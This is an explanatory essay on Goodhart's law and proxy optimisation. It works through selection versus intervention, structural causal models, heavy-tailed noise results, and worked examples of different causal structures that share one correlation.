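# Correlation and causation in models of proxies: what a proxy's correlation with a goal does not say about optimising it

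## Proxies, goals and the two ways to get a high score

A proxy is a quantity that people measure and pursue in place of a goal that they cannot easily measure. For example, a mathematics department wants its students to know mathematics, but it cannot observe their knowledge directly, so it sets an exam and uses each student's mark as a stand-in. The student's knowledge is the goal, G, and the mark is the proxy, M. Doctors, central banks and developers of AI systems also use proxies.

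The usual argument for trusting a proxy is statistical, for example that students with high marks tend to know more than students with low ones. A model that describes M and G only by their joint probability distribution (how often each pair of values occurs together) is a correlational model. People often summarise the relationship with the correlation coefficient, which is 0 when M and G have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together along a straight line. A correlational model leaves out why high marks and knowledge go together. Someone who only wants to guess a student's knowledge from the mark doesn't need the reason, but it becomes important once the department tries to increase knowledge by raising marks.

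### "For control purposes"

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had helped to estimate an apparently stable relation between the amount of money people hold, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used his work as one argument for dropping its direct limits on lending. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the relation broke down within a couple of years, in his view largely because the new regime encouraged banks to compete for deposits in new ways. He turned the experience into what he calls a jocular footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording, which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Control means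 acting on a system, so even the first version of Goodhart's law was about more than observing two quantities move together.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument, now known as the Lucas critique. He accepted that the large statistical models of the economy forecast well over short periods, but denied that anyone could use them to compare policies, because their equations summarise decisions that people make based on the policy they expect. One of his examples is the trade-off between inflation and output. While average inflation holds steady, output rises whenever prices rise faster than firms expected, so the data show a dependable link between the two. But if a government permanently raises average inflation and firms know it, the economy produces no extra output.

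People now use Goodhart's name well beyond central banking. In its broad sense, "Goodhart failure" commonly means any case in which pursuing a proxy stops serving the goal, or harms it.

### Picking a high score and making one

A college that wants a class with high marks in mathematics can admit applicants who already have high marks, or it can raise the marks of the students it has. Both methods may produce classes with identical marks.

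The first method is selection, which means picking the cases with a high proxy from those that already exist. In probability terms, the college conditions on M. Manheim and Garrabrant call whoever is pursuing the goal a "regulator". In their description, the regulator cannot observe the goal G(s) for each possible state s of a system, so it sets a threshold c and keeps only the states in which M(s) ≥ c. Selection does not change the cases themselves, so selecting an applicant does not change how much mathematics they know.

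The second method is intervention, which means setting a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the crudest version, a teacher changes a grade in the register. Manheim and Garrabrant also use this case, which they call metric manipulation. The teacher sets the proxy directly and leaves everything that normally produces it unchanged, so the grade goes up but the student has learned nothing. A better way to raise the grade is to explain the syllabus well, which raises the student's knowledge first and the grade as a result. Whether an intervention improves the goal as well as the proxy depends largely on where in the chain of causes it acts.

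A correlational model cannot distinguish these actions, because it describes only how marks and knowledge occurred together when nobody was interfering. Predicting an action's effect requires a model of what causes the mark.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each. The equation computes the variable from its direct causes and from a noise term, which stands for everything else that affects it. A thermometer on a wall gives about the smallest useful example. Let G be the temperature of the room and M the reading:

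G := U_G

M := G + U_M

The noise term U_G covers the weather, the heating and the sun through the window, and U_M covers the imprecision of the instrument. The sign ":=" marks an assignment, so the second line means that the room temperature and a small error together produce the reading, which is a stronger claim than that the two sides are equal. A diagram of the model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the only arrow is G → M.

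*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) gives the general form of a structural model. The variables are put in an order X₁, X₂, X₃, …, and each is written as Xᵢ = fᵢ(X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁, Eᵢ), where the noise terms Eᵢ are independent. Each variable depends only on earlier ones and its own noise, so the arrows never form a loop, and the model can be run by drawing the noise at random and then computing the variables in order. Many such runs yield a joint distribution over all the variables, called the observational distribution. A correlational model of M and G consists only of their observational distribution, while the structural model also includes a rule for what happens when someone interferes with the variables.

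To represent someone forcing the proxy M to the value m, we replace the equation for M with M := m and leave the other equations unchanged. This intervention is written do(M = m). On the diagram, it erases every arrow that points into M, as *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes, because M's former causes no longer influence it. Each possible intervention gives its own joint distribution, so a structural causal model amounts to a family of distributions, as Rischel and Weichwald put it. The observational distribution is the one with no intervention.

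Someone in a room at 18 degrees cups the thermometer's bulb in their hands until it reads 30. The model for this is do(M = 30), which replaces the second equation with M := 30 and leaves the first, G := U_G, unchanged, so G is still 18. A visitor who sees the reading but doesn't know about the hands has good reason to think the room is hot, because high readings normally come from hot rooms. The person holding the bulb has no such reason, because they know the reading came from warming the bulb, which has not heated the room. Rischel and Weichwald list other ways to change the reading without heating the room, including holding a lighter next to the thermometer and taping its needle in place.

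The equation M = G + U_M does not establish that the arrow runs from the room to the reading, because it can be rearranged as G = M − U_M. Passive records do not establish the direction either. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) illustrates this with a barometer. Daily records of the weather and the needle show that the two depend on each other, but an arrow in either direction would fit those records. Pushing the needle settles the direction, because the weather does not change in response.

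Another argument gives interventions no special status. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) adds a third variable to the thermometer example, whether the thermometer is in cold water. Out of the water, the reading is high in a warm room and low in a cool one. In the water, it is low in both. The reading can therefore always be worked out from the other two variables, but the room temperature can't always be, because a low reading in the water fits either a warm or a cool room. So when the third variable is added, only the reading can still be written as a function of the others.

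Acting further up the causal chain gives a different result, because an action on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. In *To do or not to do* (2021), which looks for causal relations among the devices of a smart home, turning the heater to high changes the distribution of the temperature, but forcing the temperature to 20 degrees leaves the distribution of heater settings unchanged. The example holds only without a thermostat, which would make the heater setting depend on the temperature.

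### Seeing and setting

The distinction is between two distributions of the goal. P(G | M = m) is its distribution among cases where the proxy came out at m without anyone setting it. P(G | do(M = m)) is the distribution it would have if someone set the proxy to m in every case.

In a hypothetical class of 100 students, 50 know the material. Of those 50, 45 pass the test, and 5 of the other 50 also pass. A student picked at random from those who passed therefore has a 45 in 50, or 90 per cent, chance of knowing the material. If a teacher instead records a pass for everybody, that chance falls to 50 per cent, the same as for a student picked from the whole class before the test. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives the same result for continuous quantities. If A causes B, and A follows a bell curve centred on 0, a correct model predicts that setting B to 5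 leaves A on that same curve.

The two expressions can also agree. Suppose the proxy is a heater's setting, the goal is a warm room, and no third factor affects both. Then rooms where the heater happens to be on high have the same distribution of temperatures as rooms where someone has turned it to high, so turning up the heater has the effect one would expect from the correlation. The expressions differ when the goal causes the proxy, as with the thermometer and the test, or when a common cause influences both. Even a very strong correlation is not enough to tell which of these cases applies.

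This extra power depends on equations that somebody has to supply. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the field as the science of the consequences of interventions and point out that it needs assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, also emphasises the assumptions that underlie every causal inference. A wrong arrow in the model will produce a wrong prediction that is just as precise as a correct one.

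The "do" notation treats setting M to m as a single act that changes nothing else directly, but real actions can have other effects. Holding a lighter beside a thermometer, for example, also warms a little of the air. Rischel and Weichwald call it unrealistic for a model's predictions to ignore how someone carries out an intervention, though they admit that this is customary. When an experiment contradicts a causal model, a defender can always reply that the experimenter did not perform the intervention they thought they had, and *What is causal about causal models and representations?* finds no criterion in the standard formalisms for settling the dispute. With proxies, "we raised the scores" does not specify an intervention. Nobody can predict the effect on knowledge without knowing whether the school taught the syllabus, drilled past papers or altered the register.

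### Four kinds of failure

Some Goodhart failures don't involve an intervention. Garrabrant sorted the failures into four kinds, and his later paper with Manheim develops the scheme. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of that work, gives a basketball example of each kind.

In a regressional failure, a high proxy value is partly due to noise, so the goal value is lower than the proxy value would predict. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably not play as well as the best player, who is only 6'3". In an extremal failure, the relation between proxy and goal is different at extreme proxy values than at ordinary ones. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that selection alone can produce either failure.

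A causal failure occurs only when someone intervenes to raise the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. The example here swaps the roles, making skill the proxy and height the goal, and a person takes up basketball in order to grow taller. In the remaining kind, adversarial failure, another agent with its own aims acts on the proxy because it is being used. For example, if height is used as a proxy for skill, aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

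Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyse the adversarial case using scoring formulas like those lenders apply to borrowers. In the simplest version of their model, a formula awards β points per unit of a reported characteristic, and overstating the characteristic by a units costs the applicant ca²/2. The applicant's net gain, βa − ca²/2, is largest at a = β/c. Every score therefore rises by β²/c while nobody's true prospects improve, and the rise is largest for the characteristics that had the most weight in the data without overstatement. A lender who knows c can subtract β²/c from every score and recover the original predictions. But c depends on how applicants can respond to the formula, and the data from which the lender estimated β don't contain that information.

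Writers disagree about what counts as a Goodhart failure. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* starts from a decision to change one variable, expecting another to follow as the recorded statistics suggest. Under that definition every Goodhart failure involves an action, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant also count disappointments that come from selection alone. Each kind of failure therefore needs its own analysis of how much depends on causal structure and how much was predictable just from a good statistical description. Suppose a school board has accurately measured the correlation between marks and knowledge, and knows nothing else. What does it still not know about the consequences of pursuing higher marks?

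## The proxy as the goal plus noise

A school board that knows only how marks and knowledge vary together can still predict a good deal about what happens when it picks the students with the highest marks. The usual statistical model writes the proxy as the goal plus an error:

M = G + ξ

ξ (xi) is the discrepancy between proxy and goal, usually called the noise. For a student sitting an exam, it includes lucky guesses, a bad night's sleep and questions that happened to suit them. Because ξ is defined as M minus G, every proxy satisfies the equation, whatever causes what. The equation therefore doesn't imply that the goal produces the proxy, as the thermometer's equation does. The content of the model comes from the assumptions about ξ, above all that it is independent of G, which here means that a student's luck is unrelated to what they know.

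*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses this equation to describe optimisation over a large set of options, such as research papers, strategic plans or possible settings of a neural network. Each option has a true value G and a score M, and a probability distribution describes how often each option turns up. Optimising the proxy means selecting, in the sense used so far, the fraction α of options with the highest scores. Optimising harder means making α smaller. Every question about optimisation then becomes a question about the distribution of G given that M exceeds a threshold.

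If the noise ξ is independent of the goal G, the correlation between the proxy and the goal is ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of ξ divided by the variance of G. The correlation depends only on this ratio and is close to 1 when the noise varies little compared with the goal.

### Regression to the mean

Let the goal G be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the noise ξ be independent of G and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 0.5625. The proxy M = G + ξ then has variance 1.5625 and standard deviation 1.25, so its correlation with G is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

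Suppose an option scores M = 3. Its expected goal value is the score multiplied by the goal's share of the total variance, 3 × 1/1.5625 = 1.92, and the other 1.08 is expected noise. A score of 3 could come from a goal value of 3 and no noise, or from a goal value closer to the average and some positive noise, and values closer to the average are much more common. Among options that score 3, the goal value has a standard deviation of 0.6 around 1.92, so the chance that it is at least 3 is less than 4 per cent.

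This is regression to the mean, and it accounts for all of regressional failure. The noise averages zero over all options, but high-scoring options disproportionately have positive noise. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental Goodhart effect because it occurs with every inexact measure. It is also the mildest, since anyone who knows the two variances can multiply each score by 0.64 to get an unbiased prediction of the goal. The multiplication leaves the ranking unchanged, so the option with the highest score still has the highest predicted value.

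Chambers and Healy, in *Updating Toward the Signal*, show that the expected goal lies between its overall mean and the observed score whenever the distributions of the goal and of the noise are both symmetric with a single peak, even if they are not bell curves. Without those conditions, the expected goal can fall outside that range.

The following figures are for selection from the same normal example.

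| Fraction kept | Average score | Average goal | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Top 10% | 2.19 | 1.40 | 0.48 |
| Top 1% | 3.33 | 2.13 | 0.38 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.21 | 2.69 | 0.33 |
| Top one in a million | 6.19 | 3.96 | 0.24 |

The average goal rises down the table, but so does the gap between score and goal. The correlation shrinks because the scores within a selected group lie close together, while the uncertainty about G at any given score stays at 0.6. Among the top one in a million, a slightly higher score is only weak evidence that an option is better.

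El-Mhamdi and Hoang's second theorem describes this decay. Under normal noise, the correlation ρ_α within the top fraction α eventually falls roughly as 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))). The square root and the logarithm make the fall so slow that halving the correlation found in the top thousandth means selecting roughly the top trillionth. They consider this only a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

### Why the tails matter

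The result depends on the tail of the noise, meaning how quickly probability falls for larger and larger values. An exponential tail falls by the same factor with each further unit. A normal tail falls faster than any exponential. A power-law tail, with density proportional to x^−β, falls much more slowly, so very large values stay comparatively common.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's first theorem concerns a proxy that is the sum of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponential noise. If the noise averages 0.1, the correlation between proxy and goal is about 0.94. Once the selection threshold passes 1, every option needs some noise to reach it. Exponential noise is memoryless, so the options that reach the threshold exceed it by 0.1 on average, however much noise they needed to get there. Among these options, the correlation between proxy and goal is therefore exactly zero. The threshold reaches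 1 at about the top 10 per cent, and selecting more strictly than that neither raises nor lowers the average goal, which is 0.90 in the top 10 per cent, the top 1 per cent and the top millionth.

With power-law noise, harder selection does harm. If an option needs noise of at least x to pass the threshold, the average noise when it passes is (β − 1)/(β − 2) times x, so options that need more noise overshoot by more on average. Suppose β = 3.5 and the threshold is 2. An option with G = 1 needs noise of at least 1 and averages 1.67 when it passes, for a score of 2.67. An option with G = 0 needs at least 2 and averages 3.33, for a score of 3.33. Among the options that pass, the worse ones have higher expected scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this kind of negative correlation a strong Goodhart's law, and find that it can reach about −1/2 when β is near 4, even when the noise is very small.

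If the smallest possible noise in this example is 0.1, the correlation over all options is 0.89. The average goal rises from 0.5 to a peak of about 0.90 when the selector keeps roughly the top 10 per cent. It then falls back towards 0.5, reaching 0.64 for the top one in 700 and 0.55 for the top one in 13,000, by which point the selector is choosing almost entirely on noise.

If the noise is independent of the goal, the average G of the selected options can't fall below the average of the whole pool. An option with a higher G needs less noise to reach the threshold, so it is at least as likely to be selected as an option with a lower G. Overselecting is therefore harmful only in comparison with a milder selection.

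*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both outcomes. If the noise is independent of the goal and its tail is sufficiently heavy compared with the goal's, the average goal returns to its unselected value as the threshold rises. If the tail of the noise falls faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal grows without bound. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computations for a bounded goal with log-normal noise (noise whose logarithm is normal), the average goal rose, fell and then rose again. They could not prove this and warned that the numbers might be unreliable. Log-normal noise is heavy-tailed enough for the first result to apply, so any such recovery must be temporary.

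Economists found the same reversal while studying screening, in which someone accepts every case whose noisy signal exceeds a cutoff. Lagziel and Lehrer showed that raising the cutoff can lower the average quality of the accepted cases. Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, extends their result to exponential distributions and to Pareto distributions, which are power laws. Chambers and Healy (2011), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior*, had already shown that for any goal with a limited range, some kind of noise can make a higher score worse news than a lower one.

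A theorem that Bradley Efron proved in 1965 rules out such reversals for a large class of distributions. *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014) states the theorem for independent variables whose densities are log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the density never bends upwards. Normal, uniform and exponential densities all qualify, but power laws do not. If the goal and the noise meet these conditions, the expected value of each never falls as their sum rises. Selecting for a higher proxy can therefore lower the expected goal only if the goal or the noise has a distribution outside this class, or if the noise depends on the goal.

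### From a correlation to a safe fraction

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the power-law case. In their model with a bounded goal, the correlation among the top options turns negative when the fraction kept is about the size of ε. Since ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), ε = √(1/ρ² − 1), so the smallest safe fraction can be estimated from a known correlation. They advise keeping at least the top 49 per cent when the correlation is 0.9 (the formula gives 48) and at least the top 14 per cent when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

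These numbers are only orders of magnitude, and they apply to only one family of distributions. In the power-law example above, where the correlation was 0.89, the rule would require keeping at least 52 per cent of the options, yet the average goal value rose until only about the top 10 per cent were kept. If the goal also follows a power law, strong Goodhart may appear much later. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot a case with ε = 1/256 in which it appears only at around the top one in four million. If the noise has a power-law tail thinner than the goal's, the correlation among the top options tends to 1, because very high scores then come mostly from very high goal values.

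The contrast is greater still with normal noise, where El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a selector has little to worry about while α is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). For a correlation of 0.99, that is about one in 50 billion. The same correlation can therefore give a limit of 14 per cent or one in 50 billion, depending on a tail that hardly affects the correlation. A selector needs to know about the tail as well as the correlation to judge how hard it is safe to select.

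### Noise that depends on the goal

Independence is often a poor assumption. If weak students guess more than strong ones, for example, their marks contain more luck, and the noise varies with the goal even if it averages zero for everyone. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and sort the possible outcomes by what happens as the threshold on M rises:

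| Outcome | Definition | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | M and G stay positively correlated, and the average goal approaches its maximum | Power-law goal with thinner-tailed noise |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but the average goal still approaches its maximum | Normal goal, normal noise |
| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Bounded goal, exponential noise |
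| Strong | The average goal falls to its minimum | Exponential goal with heavy-tailed noise that is largest when the goal is low |

"Strong" has a different meaning here than in the 2024 paper, where a negative correlation among top scores was enough. In the example with power-law noise, the average goal fell from 0.90 back towards 0.5. That counts as strong under the 2024 definition but only weak under the later one, because 0.5 is well above the minimum.

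For normal variables, dependence between the goal and the noise matters little. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the noise and c their covariance, which is positive when they tend to rise together. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that as the threshold m rises, the average goal among the survivors approaches m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = 1, b = 0.5625 and c = 0, the multiplier is again 0.64. A covariance of 0.3 lowers it to 0.60, and one of −0.3 raises it to 0.73. They assume that the goal varies more than the noise, which guarantees that a + c is positive. But a + c is also the covariance between proxy and goal, so if the two are jointly normal and positively correlated, selecting on the proxy always raises the expected goal, however hard the selection.

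If the goal and the noise are dependent, selecting for high proxy scores can lower the average goal, which cannot happen when they are independent. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the goal G follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. The noise has a power-law tail overall, but large values occur mostly when G is small. Raising the threshold therefore selects for large noise and small G, and the average goal approaches 0. Surprisingly, it does so faster when the noise has a lighter tail. The heavy tail makes noise dominate the top scores, but the goal values that accompany it depend on how the two are related.

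El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even worse case in 2024. Their goal has no lower limit, and the noise has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal. Only the thickness of the noise's tail varies, and it is thickest where the goal is lowest. As the selector raises the threshold, the average goal value of the selected items falls without limit. Checking the proxy for bias, or for noise whose variance depends on the goal, would not reveal the problem.

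Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the goal is standard normal, the proxy is exact when the goal lies outside the range −1 to 1, and inside that range the proxy has normal noise with variance 4. Very high scores come almost entirely from goals inside the range, because a large error there is much more likely than an exceptionally high goal. They say the average goal tends to 0 as the score rises. The correct limit is 1, but their point stands, because with independent normal noise the average would grow without bound.

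### A relation fitted in one region

Manheim and Garrabrant split extremal failure, the kind illustrated by the tallest man on record, into two cases. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the analyst fits too simple a relation to the available data. Suppose the true relation is G = M − 0.05M² and every observed score lies between 0 and 2. Over that range, a straight line with slope 0.9 fits with a correlation above 0.999. At M = 20, the line predicts that G is about 18, but it is actually 0. The squared term is too small to notice in the observed scores, but it cancels the linear term when selection pushes M to 20.

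In the second case, a change of regime, the relation changes beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built to withstand, so a given reading goes with more damage than the relation at lower speeds would predict. They also mention the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Even a relation fitted correctly below the boundary would give wrong predictions above it.

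More data of the same kind would not have prevented any of these mistakes. A correlation averages over the cases in the sample, and nearly all of them are ordinary. The example with the squared term contains no noise, so more precise measurement would only have made the analyst more confident in the line. With heavy-tailed noise, the extreme errors that will dominate under strong selection may not have appeared in the sample yet.

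### What the model predicts without a mechanism

The model of goal plus noise nonetheless predicts that high scorers will do worse on the goal than their scores suggest, and by how much. It doesn't require any account of how the scores came about, so the same calculation applies to exam marks, fund managers and wind gauges. The model also explains why a proxy may work well under mild selection and fail under hard selection, even though nobody is cheating and the options have not changed.

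If a proxy is the goal plus noise, one remedy is to stop early, keeping a larger fraction than the scores alone would justify. Another, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss, is to average several measures whose errors are independent. Averaging four measures like the one in the normal example would cut the noise variance to a quarter and raise the correlation from 0.8 to about 0.94. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that an ordinary average has a tail as heavy as the heaviest among its components, so averaging helps less when errors are heavy-tailed, which is when the danger is greatest. They point to statistical techniques that limit the influence of extreme values.

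Using the model to set a limit in advance is harder. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, read the results as suggesting that the relative thickness of the two tails mainly determines the outcome, though they note that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. They add that nobody can examine the tail of ξ when the goal can't be written down. They therefore argue that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems, because the discrepancy can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves out. The theorems support only part of that argument, since they show the consequences of a heavy tail but not how common heavy tails are. The few reward models that Kwa and colleagues sampled looked mostly light-tailed.

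### A fixed pool of options

All of these results assume that the optimiser selects from an existing pool of options with a fixed joint distribution of M and G, so a stricter threshold only discards more of the pool. This assumption fits a college choosing among applicants reasonably well. It fits less well when acting on the proxy changes how M and G are produced, as when a school changes its teaching in response to its results. The joint distribution then changes too, and the old value of ρ describes only the distribution before the change.

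El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise the problem themselves with a simulated recommender system. At each of 100 steps, an algorithm shows a user some content, represented as a single number. The user says whether they would prefer a higher or lower number, and the algorithm moves the next item in that direction. The user's current taste is a weighted average of a fixed inner preference and everything the algorithm has shown them so far, so the recommendations gradually change that taste. Satisfaction is high when the content is close to the user's current taste. The algorithms differ only in a setting ω, which controls how far they move the content at each step.

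The proxy and the goal are the same satisfaction formula with one different coefficient. The weight of the user's inner preference against the accumulated content is 50 in the proxy and 5 in the goal, so the designer has underestimated how easily content shifts the user's taste. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 values of ω and found a correlation of 0.8 between proxy and goal, the same as in the normal example above. The best value for the goal, ω = 0.31, had a goal score of 56,539. The value with the highest proxy score, ω = 0.19, had a goal score of 986, less than 2 per cent as much. In the normal example, the top scorer's goal value only fell somewhat short of its proxy score.

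They describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling evidence, and one set of hand-picked coefficients can't show how often such collapses happen. It does show how a causal process appears in the model. The model still applies formally, since each ω is a draw from a fixed distribution, with one proxy score and one goal score. The user's changing taste affects those scores, but it appears in the equation M = G + ξ only as a heavier tail in the discrepancy ξ. An analyst who had studied that tail would advise the designer to select less aggressively. An analyst who knew how the recommendations affect the user would instead change the 50 to a 5, after which proxy and goal would coincide and the designer could select as hard as they liked.

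El-Mhamdi and Hoang also concede that when an algorithm changes its own environment, the goal and the discrepancy are probably not independent, in which case most of their theorems do not apply. In a later workshop paper, *On the strength of goodhart's law* (2025), Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi name causality as a central question in formalising the law and distinguish several causal structures that can link a proxy to a goal.

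## The same correlation with different causal structures

Suppose a school finds that students who complete more mathematics homework know more mathematics. Let M be the amount of homework a student completes and G their knowledge of mathematics, both in standard units, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Both follow a normal curve, and their correlation is 0.8. The school is considering making every student do more homework.

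Three different explanations fit this finding. Doing homework may teach mathematics. Students who already know the mathematics may find homework easier and so finish more of it. Or students interested in the subject may do more homework and learn more in class, in which case interest is a common cause, U, and homework and knowledge have no effect on each other. The table shows each explanation as a structural causal model, in which U and the e terms are independent standard normal variables.

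| Model | Homework | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, M → G | M := e₁ | G := 0.8M + 0.6e₂ |
| Reverse, G → M | M := 0.8G + 0.6e₁ | G := e₂ |
| Common cause, M ← U → G | M := √0.8·U + √0.2·e₁ | G := √0.8·U + √0.2·e₂ |

### One distribution, different effects

In the forward model, G has variance 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and its covariance with M is 0.8. The reverse model is the same with M and G swapped, so it has the same variances and covariance. In the common-cause model, each variable has variance 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and the part they share gives them a covariance of √0.8 × √0.8 = 0.8. Because every variable is a sum of independent normal terms, M and G are jointly normal in each model, and a joint normal distribution depends only on the means, variances and covariance. The three models therefore have the same joint distribution as well as the same correlation.

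Students whose homework happens to be at M = 2 have an average knowledge of 1.6, whichever model is true. Now suppose the school makes every student do that much homework, which is the intervention do(M = 2). In the forward model, knowledge becomes 0.8 × 2 + 0.6e₂, with an average of 1.6. In the reverse model, the intervention replaces only the equation for M, so average knowledge stays at 0. It also stays at 0 in the common-cause model, where interest still determines knowledge.

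The reverse and common-cause models give the same result for compulsory homework but different results for other policies. Suppose the school tries to raise interest in mathematics instead. To compare the effects, every model must include interest (U), which can be an intermediate step in the forward and reverse models. In the forward model, homework might create interest, which leads to learning (M → U → G). In the reverse model, knowledge might create interest, and interested students might do more homework (G → U → M). If each step multiplies the previous variable by √0.8 and adds √0.2 times fresh noise, the two steps together reproduce the original relation between M and G.

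| | Forward | Reverse | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average G where M happens to be 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Average G after do(M = 2) | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average M after do(G = 2) | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Average G after do(U = 2) | 1.79 | 0 | 1.79 |
| Average M after do(U = 2) | 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Raising students' interest improves their knowledge in the common-cause model, but in the reverse model it only leads them to do more homework. Surveying students' interest would not show which model is correct, because the models also have the same joint distribution of interest, homework and knowledge. In both, interest has a correlation of about 0.89 with homework and with knowledge, and homework and knowledge are unrelated among students with equal interest.

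Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a similar example with a chain of yes-or-no variables, X → Z → Y, in which each variable copies the one before it with occasional errors. The reversed chain, Y → Z → X, yields identical records. If each copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time, setting X to 1 gives Y an 82 per cent chance of being 1 in the first chain and a 50 per cent chance in the reversed one.

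### Why a better statistic does not help

The argument against inferring the effect of homework from the school's records has six steps:

1. A statistic is a number that someone computes from the recorded values of M and G.
2. How often a statistic takes each possible value, over repeated random samples, depends only on the joint distribution of M and G.
3. The forward, reverse and common-cause models have the same joint distribution.
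4. Every statistic therefore behaves identically in all of them.
5. The average of G under do(M = 2) is 1.6 in the forward model and 0 in the reverse and common-cause models.
6. No statistic can therefore be a correct estimate of that average in every model.

Besides the correlation coefficient, the first step covers rank correlations, measures of curved relationships, the output of a neural network trained on the records, and estimates of the tail of the discrepancy M − G. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis, that tail determined how strongly a selector could safely optimise M. Here the discrepancy is normal with variance 0.4 in every model. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the joint distribution, but that distribution is the same in all three models, so someone who began by giving each model a probability of one third would still do so after recording a million students.

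Normal distributions make the calculation easy, but the problem arises with any joint distribution. According to *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017), every joint distribution of two real-valued variables X and Y has a structural model in which Y is a function of X and independent noise. Swapping the names gives another model, in which X is a function of Y and independent noise. In the first model, X is drawn from its own distribution, and a random number between 0 and 1 then sets Y's percentile among cases with the same X. If the number is 0.3, Y takes the value that 30 per cent of those cases fall below.

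Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Suppose a hidden common cause produces all of the dependence between X and Y. A reward that depends only on X and Y gives the system no reason to reject the false hypothesis that X causes Y. The system can reject it by setting X itself and recording Y, provided it chooses X's value independently of X's usual causes. The school could similarly assign extra homework by lottery. This would increase the chosen students' knowledge in the forward model, but would not change it in the reverse or common-cause models.

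### A positive slope and a negative effect

In the homework example, acting on the correlation is at worst useless. It can also be harmful. Let M now be the number of past exam papers a student works through, G the student's knowledge and U how keen the student is:

M := U + e₁

G := −0.5M + 2U + e₂

U, e₁ and e₂ are independent normal variables with variance 1. Each extra paper lowers knowledge by half a unit, perhaps because it takes time away from learning new material. But keen students do more papers and also learn much more in other ways.

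M has variance 2. Its covariance with G is −0.5 × 2 from the direct effect plus 2 × 1 from keenness, which equals 1. The slope of the line that best predicts G from M is the covariance divided by the variance of M, or 1/2, so students who do one more paper than others know half a unit more on average. Doing one more paper lowers a student's knowledge by half a unit, but the students who do one more are on average half a unit keener, which adds a full unit.

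If a college admitted the 10% of applicants who had done the most past papers, its students would average 2.48 on M (past papers) and 1.24 on G (knowledge). But if a school made all its students do 2.48 units of past papers, their average knowledge would fall to −1.24. In medicine, a similar reversal can produce the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment harms patients even though it improves a marker correlated with better health.

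Even a higher correlation would not guarantee the sign of the effect. In the model M := √0.9·U + √0.1·e and G := −M + √3.6·U, both variables have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, as in the homework example, but raising M by one unit lowers G by one unit. Other coefficients can give an effect of any size in either direction while keeping the correlation at 0.8.

In a population invented by Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps these patients and harms the rest. Only resistant patients have hypertension, and physicians mostly prescribe the drug to patients with hypertension. Among those who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. But if everyone took it, only 25 per cent would survive, and if nobody did, 40 per cent would. The physicians' prescriptions are sensible, but a health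 official who knew only the observed survival rates and gave the drug to everyone would cause many deaths.

When the outcome is yes or no, the records put some limits on the effect. Patients who chose to take the drug would have had the same outcome if everyone had been made to take it. Those who took it and survived are 21.5 per cent of the population, and those who didn't take it are 71 per cent, so survival if everyone were treated must lie between 21.5 and 92.5 per cent. By the same reasoning, survival if nobody were treated must lie between 22.7 and 51.7 per cent. The drug could therefore change survival by anything from a loss of 30 percentage points to a gain of 70. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero.

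### The causal hierarchy theorem

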